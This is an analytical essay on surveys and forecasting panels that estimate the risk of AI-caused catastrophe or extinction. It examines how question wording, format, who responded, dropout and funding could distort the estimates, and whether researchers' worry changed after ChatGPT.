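Still, the two columns don't isolate ChatGPT's effect. After the first round, the superforecasters moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another, and new people added forecasts. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last update. The news, the debate and the newcomers could each have changed the medians. It would be more useful to compare forecasts from just before and just after that update, using only people who forecast both times.

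The third group that comes close to allowing a before-and-after comparison is the 11 skeptics in the adversarial collaboration. They forecast AI extinction in the tournament, before ChatGPT, and existential catastrophe in April 2023, after it. Each gave less than 1% in the tournament, but at least one gave 3% in April. That person may have become more worried, or may have given a higher estimate because the April question also counted a permanent collapse of civilization. The median skeptic was still at only 0.10%, so the group as a whole can't have become much more worried. The institute chose these people because their estimates were low, so they can't represent superforecasters as a whole, let alone AI researchers.

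### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a proper panel in 2025, too late to measure the effect of ChatGPT, and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer.

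In May and June 2026, panelists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance of an AI disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, much the same event as in the 2022 tournament. But they gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the first, AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the second, it progresses rapidly and by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

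| AI disaster that kills over 10% of people (medians) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts in 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts in 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A person's overall estimate is an average of their estimates for different rates of progress, weighted by how likely they think each rate is. Someone who puts the risk by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, and thinks the two equally likely, has an overall estimate of 6%. With any other weights, their overall estimate still can't exceed 10% unless they think some rate in between is more dangerous than rapid progress. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had a median estimate of 12%.

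The typical panel expert in 2026 was therefore probably somewhat less worried about this outcome than the typical AI expert in the tournament. This difference does not show that worry declined, because the tournament figure comes from 30 people and the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. Still, the comparison is evidence that several years of rapid progress had not pushed experts' estimates far above their level before ChatGPT.

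The panel experts' median risk estimate for 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. This seems to conflict with the AI Impacts surveys, where expected dates moved closer but catastrophe estimates did not clearly rise. People may see the connection when a question presents two rates of progress side by side, but not revise their risk estimates every time their expected dates change. The results may also differ because the panel's rapid scenario, with superhuman AI by 2030, is far more extreme than a change in the expected date from 2060 to 2047.

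Experts and superforecasters roughly agree about some kinds of harm from AI. The median panel expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

The panel's most direct evidence of how individuals changed their views is about the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares the two sets of answers from 264 experts and superforecasters. The experts' mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

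Although those rises were small, 15% of participants went up by more than one level over nine months, and 11% went down by more than one. If catastrophe estimates shifted in the same way after ChatGPT, many researchers could have changed their minds even though the median stayed at 5%.

Some of the movement must be noise, since few people who spread their probability over a whole scale would give the same numbers nine months later. Any panel asked about catastrophe would have this problem, and it could be severe at low probabilities. A person who says 1% one year and 3% the next has tripled their estimate, but may have been guessing both times.

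## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Someone who has never settled on a probability of catastrophe has to come up with one while reading the question, so the wording can affect their answer. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents one of three wordings of the direct extinction question. The share answering 10% or more was 47% with the general wording, 51% with the loss-of-control wording and 41% with the 100-year wording.

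### A part that looks more likely than the whole

The 51% is odd because a narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that contains it. The general wording covers everything in the loss-of-control wording, and it also covers other cases, such as terrorists using an obedient AI system to design a plague.

The difference of four percentage points has a standard error of 2.4 points, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. The means are stronger evidence. The mean was 19.4% with the loss-of-control wording and 16.2% with the general one, a difference of 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.2. In 2022 the gap was in the same direction, at 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.7. Combining the two years gives a gap of about 3.5 points, more than three standard errors from zero, so the wording probably did affect the answers.

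One possible reason is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. "Human inability to control" AI gives respondents part of an explanation for how extinction would happen, while "future AI advances" leaves them to work it out. Some respondents may also have taken the inability for granted and estimated only how likely it was to end in extinction. Their higher answers would then be consistent with lower answers to the broader question, because they would have been estimating something different.

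Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that if one group puts the risk within a century at 5% or more, and another group puts a more specific version of the risk at 5% or more, then researchers as a whole must put the total risk at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, the median of 10% for loss of control would imply a median of at least 10% for the general wording, but that median was 5%. This inconsistency weakens Grace's argument, because inferences from one wording to another only work if the answers are consistent. The 5% figure itself doesn't need the argument, because it comes directly from answers to the general wording.

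Estimates were lower when the question was limited to the next 100 years, as logic requires. The share answering 10% or more was six percentage points lower than with the general wording, a difference of 2.5 standard errors. The mean was only 1.8 points lower, which could be chance. Taken at face value, the means imply that respondents placed almost nine tenths of the risk within the next century, which is reasonable given that, as a group, they gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047.

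### One probability or five

The format of the question made a larger difference than any of these changes in wording. In October 2023, the mean catastrophe estimate was 9% on the five-outcome question and 16.2% on the general wording of the direct extinction question. Nearly the same people answered both questions, so differences between respondents can't explain the gap. The gap's standard error is less than one point.

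The median answer to both questions is 5%, and Grace and colleagues describe the answers as close, but the higher answers differ.

| Comparison | Mean estimates | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| General and loss-of-control wordings, 2023 | 16.2% and 19.4% | +3.2 |
| General and 100-year wordings, 2023 | 16.2% and 14.4% | −1.8 |
| Five-outcome question and general wording, 2023 | 9% and 16.2% | +7.2 |
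| Five-outcome question, 2022 and 2023 | 14% and 9% | −5 |
| General wording, 2022 and 2023 | 15.7% and 16.2% | +0.5 |
| Loss-of-control wording, 2022 and 2023 | 20.5% and 19.4% | −1.1 |

The answers therefore differed more between question formats in a single month than they did over the fourteen months that included ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters. Comparing a 2022 figure from one format with a 2023 figure from the other can show either a fall or a rise. The estimate falls by nearly seven points from the general wording in 2022 to the five-outcome question in 2023, and rises by more than five from the five-outcome question to the loss-of-control wording.

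The two questions differ in at least four ways that might explain the gap. First, people answering the five-outcome question must assume that HLMI will exist. This should raise their estimates, since a world with HLMI is presumably more dangerous than one without it, so it makes the gap harder to explain. For example, a researcher might think HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving and give catastrophe a 9% chance if it does. To reach an overall estimate of 16.2%, they would have to give catastrophe a 45% chance if HLMI never arrives.

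The way each question describes the harm is a more likely explanation for the gap. The direct question explicitly includes permanent and severe disempowerment. On the five-outcome question, a respondent who imagines humans living in comfort without any power might call that "on balance bad" or even neutral. The mean for "on balance bad" was 18% in 2023, so it could easily include the seven-point difference. But "extremely bad" is also broader in some respects, since it can include a lasting dictatorship run by humans. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some mentioned other outcomes in their comments.

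The order of the questions may matter too. Respondents answered the five-outcome question earlier and reached the direct extinction question at the end of a survey that took about 16 minutes, after thinking about AI's future for most of that time. Anyone could test this explanation with the survey's public data, though no one has. A random half of respondents rated a list of worrying scenarios, including misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire first mentioned extinction. If thinking about risks raises people's estimates, that half should have given "extremely bad" a higher probability than the other half did.

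The last difference is that the five answers must add up to 100%, so a respondent who puts 30% on "extremely bad" has to take it from the four other outcomes listed. The direct question gives no other outcomes to weigh against extinction.

### The pull toward equal shares

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* explains that when people know little about a subject, they tend to start by giving every listed option an equal chance and then adjust too little. As a result, their answers depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

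*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes an experiment that asked the same question in two ways. Some people estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and their answers leaned toward one half. Others estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which brings to mind seven days, and their answers leaned toward one seventh. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, found support for this effect, called partition dependence, but concluded that it varied more with context than the researchers had expected.

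A simple model shows which way the pull would act on a catastrophe estimate. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind, which mixes a person's real view of an event with a belief in equal chances. With M options and a weight w on equal chances:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1 / M)

When a question lists five outcomes, answers are pulled toward 20%. If w is 10%, a researcher who believes the risk is 5% would answer 6.5%, and one who believes it is 40% would answer 38%. Most people put less than 20% on "extremely bad", so the five-option layout would raise most answers. A question about a single event has only two possible outcomes, so answers are pulled toward 50%, and the researcher who believes the risk is 5% would answer 9.5%.

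Partition dependence therefore predicts higher answers to the direct question, which is what the survey found, but it does not easily explain the size of the gap. In this model the gap between the two formats is always 30 points times w, so a gap of 7.2 points requires a weight of 24%. Nobody with that weight could answer below 12% on the direct question, but half of the people who saw the general wording answered 5% or less. A pull that strong could therefore have affected at most some of the respondents.

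A single weight doesn't fit both years either. In 2022 the gap between the formats was only 1.7 points, which would require a weight of about 6%. It is hard to see why the weight would be four times as large in 2023, when the same wording went to similar people.

The pull toward 50% also doesn't show up when respondents are sorted by how much they had thought about the subject. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, the effect is stronger in people who know less, so on the direct question, people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines should have answered closer to 50% than people who had thought a lot. Their median was lower, at 5% against 9%. This doesn't rule out a pull, since their real beliefs may have been lower still, but it doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity inflates the estimates.

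If the pull exists, it would make a real change look smaller, but it could not turn a rise into a fall. With a weight of 10%, a five-point fall in the mean answer would mean that average beliefs had fallen by about 5.6 points.

### Odds instead of percentages

The largest known framing effect on this subject comes from surveys of the public. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they showed people from that survey ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then estimated the chance of extinction from AI by filling in the blank in "1 in X". Their median answer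 was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than the median in the first survey.

Karger discusses the result in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* and suggests that many people can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000 when they write down a small probability. His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a journalist that as an optimist she would put the chance of extinction from AI at about 15%. Some people may give a percentage more to show how hopeful or worried they feel than to estimate a probability.

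The lower figure isn't obviously the true one. The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which mattered. When Karger's team removed the rarest examples from the list, several participants chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. If so, the team could have made the estimate larger or smaller by choosing different examples.

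As of that interview in 2024, nobody had tried the experiment on AI researchers or superforecasters. Researchers use probabilities at work, so the wording should change their answers less, but even a much weaker effect could matter. A drop of three orders of magnitude, instead of nearly six, would turn 5% into 1 in 20,000.

Grace gives several reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ for doubting that the survey answers are inflated in this way. One is that a person who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is sensible, but by the same reasoning, the college graduates couldn't have given a median of 2%, as they did, if they really believed the risk was something like 1 in 30 million. Either rounding isn't how the effect works or they had no settled belief to round, and the second possibility is as worrying for a survey as the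 first.

Grace also points to the higher answers. If respondents who answer 5% really mean a tiny fraction of a percent, it is hard to say what the many who answer 10% or 50% mean. This is a better argument, because confusion about small numbers is unlikely to have produced so many large ones. It applies most strongly to the mean, which depends mainly on high answers.

In the published paper, Grace and colleagues repeat a reply based on respondents who had thought more about the subject. This group's median answer to the direct question was higher than everyone else's, although its members had presumably encountered other low-probability events. If exposure to rare events led people to cut their estimates drastically, the group's median should have been lower.

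That result counts against the simplest version of the worry, that high estimates come only from people who have never considered the question. The test is indirect, because thinking about smarter-than-human machines doesn't necessarily give people practice with odds of one in a million, and people who discuss AI risk usually use percentages. And if worried people spend more time on the subject, that could hide a tendency for thinking about it to lower estimates.

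The tournament's AI experts still gave a median of 3% after four months of forecasting rare disasters, which is some further support for Grace. But they answered in percentages, so settling the question would still require showing half of a sample of AI researchers a list of rare events and asking them for odds.

### The charge of alarmism

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. In early 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints from several people AI Impacts had invited to participate. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the 2023 questionnaire. He said that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and objected that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built. He thought almost any result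 from such questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it might happen, or what the imagined AI could do and when. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

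Grace answered that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. On the funding, she pointed to an essay she had written on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and said opinions within AI Impacts varied more than people assumed.

Both complaints about wording can be partly checked against the survey's results. Dietterich's point about assuming HLMI applies to the five-outcome question, which produced the lowest estimates of the four questions. The direct extinction question does not assume HLMI, and its estimates were higher. The loss-of-control question, which bears on van Erven's point, partly specifies a mechanism, and it produced the highest estimates. A fuller account of how extinction would happen might lower the estimates, since a detailed scenario gives respondents more to disbelieve. But the survey provides no evidence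 that vague wording raised them.

A broader version of the criticism is harder to test. All of these questions mention extinction, and merely mentioning a possibility can make it seem more worth taking seriously. The 2023 survey also asked respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, including less extreme dangers. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because of badly set goals ranked below authoritarian control, inequality and biased AI systems. These ratings alone would give a reader a different picture of the field's priorities than the extinction figures alone.

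Dietterich also told Scientific American that most respondents probably don't carry out a careful risk analysis, and the questionnaire doesn't require them to justify their numbers. The framing effects support his view of the respondents, because people who had worked out an estimate beforehand would have given much the same one whichever wording they saw.

### Bias in the level and bias in the trend

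For a comparison of 2022 with 2023, a biased question can still be useful. Suppose the average answer equals the average belief plus an error caused by the wording. Then:

change in answers = change in belief + change in the error

Alarming questions, the tendency to give each option an equal share and the habit of answering in percentages could all make 5% or 9% a poor measure of what researchers believed. If they distort the answers by the same amount in both years, the difference between the years could still be roughly right.

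In all three surveys, for example, the fixed-date format produced later forecasts for HLMI than the fixed-probability format, so the forecasts from at least one format must be wrong. But with both formats, the expected date became earlier between 2022 and 2023.

The effect of wording isn't always constant from one survey to the next, however. Grace and colleagues describe the full automation of labor as quite similar to HLMI, yet respondents expected it about 75 years later than HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. Because the size of the gap changed, the trend between 2016 and 2022 depended on which question was asked.

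The loss-of-control wording produced mean catastrophe estimates 4.8 points higher than the general wording before ChatGPT and 3.2 points higher after it. This change is well within sampling error and is consistent with a constant bias, but the 2022 groups were so small that the comparison could have missed a shift of several points.

The gap between the formats grew from 1.7 to 7.2 points, an increase of 5.5 points with a standard error of at most 2.5. If both questions had measured the same belief, each with a constant error, the gap would have stayed the same.

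Both trends could be accurate, because the questions measure slightly different beliefs, but this is unlikely. If researchers had come to think HLMI less dangerous but more likely to arrive, their answers to the five-outcome question could have fallen while their estimate of the overall risk stayed the same. But to offset a fall from 14% to 9%, the probability that HLMI ever arrives would have had to rise by more than half, for example from 60% to 93%.

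Alternatively, the events of 2023 may have changed how researchers read the wording. In the summer of 2022, a researcher may have read "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as including any terrible result of AI, with extinction as only one example. By October 2023, after some of the most famous people in the field had signed an open letter about extinction, the same researcher may have counted only human extinction. Estimates on the five-outcome question would then fall without anyone becoming less worried. Answers to the direct question would hardly change, because it states the harm explicitly.

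A change in how respondents read "extremely bad" could explain a small part of the fall, but probably not most of it. If people had stopped counting lesser disasters as "extremely bad", most of that probability should have moved to the next category, "on balance bad". But the mean for "on balance bad" rose by only one point, while the means for the neutral and "on balance good" outcomes rose by three points each.

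Interviews could test this more directly. AI Impacts tries out its questions on volunteers, who explain aloud what they think each question means as they answer it. If it had done this with the five-outcome question both before and after ChatGPT, the recordings might show a change in what "extremely bad" brought to mind. Interviews held now could show only how researchers read the phrase today.

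## Who was asked and who answered

The fall in the mean catastrophe estimate on the five-outcome question, from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, may be partly due to who answered. The 2016 mean is one reason to take this possibility seriously. Grace and colleagues leave it out of their paper, but AI Impacts puts it at 9% in its account of the 2022 survey. Zhang and colleagues found a mean of 7% in 2019, so the four means in order are 9%, 7%, 14% and 9%. Either researchers were unusually worried in the summer of 2022, or something about that survey made them seem so.

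### Two venues in 2022 and six in 2023

In 2022, AI Impacts listed everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before and invited a random half of them. Another research team surveyed the other half. In 2023, AI Impacts invited every author it could reach from six venues, adding ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to the original two.

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
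|---|---|---|
| Year in which the people invited had published | 2021 | 2022 |
| Venues | 2 | 6 |
| People contacted | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| People who responded | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Respondents who answered the five-outcome question | 559 (76%) | 2,704 (97%) |
| Respondents who reached the end | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |

Inviting a random half only makes a sample smaller, but adding four venues could skew it, because AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics than the original two, NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues report that authors from the original two, who made up 58% of the 2023 sample, had "very similar opinions to the full sample".

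The table Grace and colleagues cite for this compares only forecasts of dates. Authors from the original venues and the other authors differed by about three months on when HLMI would arrive, and by less than a year on 35 of the 38 milestones. The table omits the five-outcome question and the direct extinction question, and the paper reports no catastrophe estimates by venue elsewhere. Agreement about dates is weak evidence of agreement about risk, since expected dates and catastrophe estimates did not move together between 2022 and 2023.

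If authors from the original venues still had a mean of 14% in 2023, the other 42% of the sample, from the new venues, would have had to average about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. On the general wording of the direct extinction question, the same reasoning gives the authors from the new venues a mean of about 17%. It seems very unlikely that one group would average 2% on one question and 17% on the other. Adding the new venues therefore can't explain the whole fall, though it could explain some of it. If authors from the new venues averaged 7%, the mean at the original venues would have been 10.4%, a fall of 3.6 points instead of 5.

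Everyone in the 2023 sample had published in 2022, and ChatGPT came out near the end of that year, so nearly all of them were working in AI before its release. This makes the before-and-after comparison fairer, because newcomers can't have changed the average. But it also means that the 2023 survey largely missed the people whom ChatGPT drew into the field, so its results can't show whether they were more or less worried than established researchers.

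Some people published at NeurIPS or ICML in both 2021 and 2022, and a few of them probably answered both surveys. AI Impacts has not published a comparison of their answers before and after ChatGPT's release, which would be the closest thing to a panel study of AI researchers over that period.

### People who stopped partway

About 25% of the people who started the 2022 survey did not finish it, compared with 5% in 2023. If those who dropped out in 2022 were less worried than those who finished, the 2022 mean was too high, and part of the later fall came from more of the less worried people finishing the survey.

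Dropout could explain at most 3.4 points of the five-point fall in the mean for "extremely bad" between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 179 respondents gave no answer to the five-outcome question. If all of them had answered 0% for "extremely bad", which is implausible, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 9% of 2023. If their answers had averaged half those of the other respondents, the mean would have been 12.3%, and dropout would explain 1.7 points.

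Dropout could have had more effect on the share of people answering 10% or more, which fell from 48% to 38%. If all of the 179 would have answered below 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36%. But AI Impacts put the direct extinction question at the end of the 2023 survey, and its mean answer barely changed, which suggests that dropout didn't have a large effect.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace calculates a worst case for the 2023 survey. If the 5% of people who left the survey early were the least worried, and another 5% of the least worried skipped the extinction question, the medians would still be 5%. This is convincing for 2023, but it doesn't carry over to 2022. If the 179 people missing that year were the least worried, the true median would be about a third of the way up the answers AI Impacts received. A quarter of those answers were 0%, so the median could have been well below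 5%.

The "order and flow of the questions" also changed between the two surveys, according to AI Impacts. In 2023, the five-outcome question came on the third page. Its position in 2022 has to be inferred from the response counts. Grace and colleagues report that more than 90% of the people who saw a question answered it. If that held for the five-outcome question in 2022, at most 621 people saw it, and at least 117 had already left. Very few left afterwards, since 559 people answered the question and 536 reached the end. This pattern would make sense if the question came late in the 2022 survey.

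Moving a question from late in the survey to early might have lowered the answers to it, if thinking about AI's future for several minutes raises people's estimates. This could also explain why the two questions about catastrophe gave similar means in 2022 and very different ones in 2023, if both came late in 2022 and only one was moved. Unlike dropout or the new venues, this explanation implies a fall on one question and no change on the other.

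That explanation is an inference from a few totals. If the 2016 survey used the same question order as the 2022 survey, order can't explain why the mean was 9% in 2016. The complete questionnaires are public, so anyone could compare the question's position in each. Asking half of a new sample the question early and the other half late would measure the effect directly.

### People who never answered

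Roughly five out of six people invited did not respond in both years. Grace and colleagues consider their 15% response rate typical for a large expert survey, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that predicts about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. It is also well above the 4% that AI Impacts reports for a similarly sized survey of AI researchers in 2025. But a low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't, and in that case a higher rate can still mislead.

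To look for differences, Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 people who had answered in 2023 and 589 who had not, and looked up public information about them. They found four groups that had answered less often:

- Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common among respondents, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
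- People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the people contacted in general.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond.

Survey researchers often correct for such gaps by reweighting, which means counting the answers of an underrepresented group more heavily. The correction to the mean is:

correction = (group's share of people invited − group's share of respondents) × (group's mean − everyone else's mean)

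Suppose 30% of the people invited worked in industry but only 20% of respondents did, which is close to the gap that Grace and colleagues found. Suppose also that industry researchers gave a mean catastrophe estimate of 5% and everyone else gave 10%. The survey's mean would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10%, or 9%. With the correct shares, it would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10%, or 8.5%. The correction is half a percentage point, even though one group's estimate is twice the other's. In the real survey, the two groups had the same median. A gap of this size in the shares would move the mean by five points only if the two groups' means differed by 50 points.

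The corrections may also partly offset each other. People who had studied in Asia gave a higher median on the direct extinction question. Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that, for this reason, a perfectly representative survey would have found slightly more worry.

All of this evidence comes from 2023. If industry researchers and women were just as reluctant to answer in 2022, the distortion was about the same in both surveys and has little effect on the change between them. AI Impacts has not published a similar check for 2022, so nobody knows whether these groups were as reluctant that year.

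### Whether worried researchers answered more often

Reweighting can't correct for differences in opinion between the people who responded and those who didn't, because nobody knows what the second group thinks. These differences can bias a result far more than differences in employer or gender can.

A change in who responds can shift a survey's mean even if no one changes their mind. For example, if a fifth of all AI researchers had a mean catastrophe estimate of 30% and the rest had a mean of 4%, the field's mean would be 9.2%. If 33% of the worried group and 13% of the others answered one survey, the overall response rate would be 17% and the mean would be about 14%. If 15% of both groups answered the next survey, the mean would be 9.2%. These overall response rates and means match those of 2022 and 2023 almost exactly.

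The 2022 and 2023 surveys had similar response rates but may have appealed to different people. In 2023, AI Impacts first offered $50 to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Its description of the 2022 survey mentions no payment, though Grace writes that the team has tried different amounts over the years. If the 2022 respondents received little or nothing, those who answered may have been unusually interested in the future of AI. AI Impacts also kept the 2022 survey open for more than seven weeks, while most people had nine days to answer in 2023.

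As with the new venues, the direct extinction question counts against this explanation, because its answers hardly changed.

The more common objection is that the estimates may be too high in every year, because people who worry about extinction are more willing to take a survey about it. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably respond more often, and mentions that a handful of people wrote to check that safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But she gives several reasons to think this has little effect on the result.

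Few people knew the survey would ask about risk when they agreed to take it. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though it linked to earlier surveys and named the team's institutions, so a curious person could have found out more. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. She saw no clear effect on response rates, but notes that this was not a careful experiment. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

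The $50 payment was also meant to attract people with no special interest in the topic. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace treats this figure as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

Her strongest reply is that the median on the extinction questions was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little". People who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because they feel strongly about it, so enthusiasts can't be the source of the 5% median.

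This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the headline figure, but it applies only to the median, not the mean, and only to 2023, when the mean was back at its 2016 level. Grace gives no such figure for 2022. A person can also be uneasy about AI without having thought about it much. About 40% of the 2023 respondents had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, but without the same figure for non-respondents, we can't tell whether that is normal for the field.

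The Harvard event study by Kestin and Soares shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people they matched was in the 40% to 60% range. The question was adapted from the general wording of the direct extinction question, on which AI researchers had a median of 5% in 2023. Self-selection doesn't account for the whole gap. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, the poll took place more than two years later, and respondents were told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. They also chose from seven ranges instead of filling in a blank.

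A second question in the same poll allows a cleaner comparison, because a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates used the same wording. Both asked, in the exact words of the 2023 open letter, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with about 40% of the undergraduates. The undergraduates were younger and answered two years earlier, but a gap of more than 50 points at one university is probably due largely to who chose to attend a talk about extinction.

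The Harvard results also bear on Grace's strongest reply. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people had already heard about the arguments and their estimates before the talk. Someone who used Grace's test on that audience, setting aside everyone who knew the subject well, would probably have found a similar median among the rest and could have concluded that self-selection was harmless. The test can fail when people unfamiliar with the subject also select themselves. It is more trustworthy for the AI Impacts survey, whose invitation was vague, than for an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

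Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect, which might show whether non-respondents hold different views. If a random tenth of the sample were offered $500 and half of them answered, researchers would learn what many of the usual non-respondents believe.

### The funders

Grace and colleagues name two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both also support work on reducing AI risks. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund encouraged the survey but never paid for it, because the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt. Critics suspect that a team with such backers might, even unintentionally, produce the alarming results they expect.

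In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then feel obliged to bias the results.

That is a better defense against a charge of dishonesty than against the subtler worry that funders can influence a field by choosing which questions to pay for, without asking for a particular answer. Without funders sympathetic to the subject, there might be no survey about extinction, and surveys about other harms might have received more attention. The best protection is that outsiders can check the work, since the team made its data public and registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance.

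The funding matters less for the comparison over time. Sympathetic funders might explain a high estimate in every survey, but they don't explain well why the mean fell by a third in the year when fear of AI made the most headlines.

### Public warnings are not a sample

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) then collected warnings from nine experts. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the industry to slow down. These warnings are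 serious evidence of what these people think, and some of them know about systems the public hasn't seen. But the warnings are very weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because they come only from people who chose to give one. A researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to announce it, and few reporters would cover it if they did. If only 1% of the 20,066 authors whose addresses AI Impacts found in 2023 expected a catastrophe, those roughly 200 people could still fill a long open letter, and the letter might look much the same if the true share were 20%. Warnings are also poor evidence of a trend, because the same people often repeat them, and could do so whether the field had grown more worried, less worried or not changed. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma,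 2026) reported another warning from him in September 2026.
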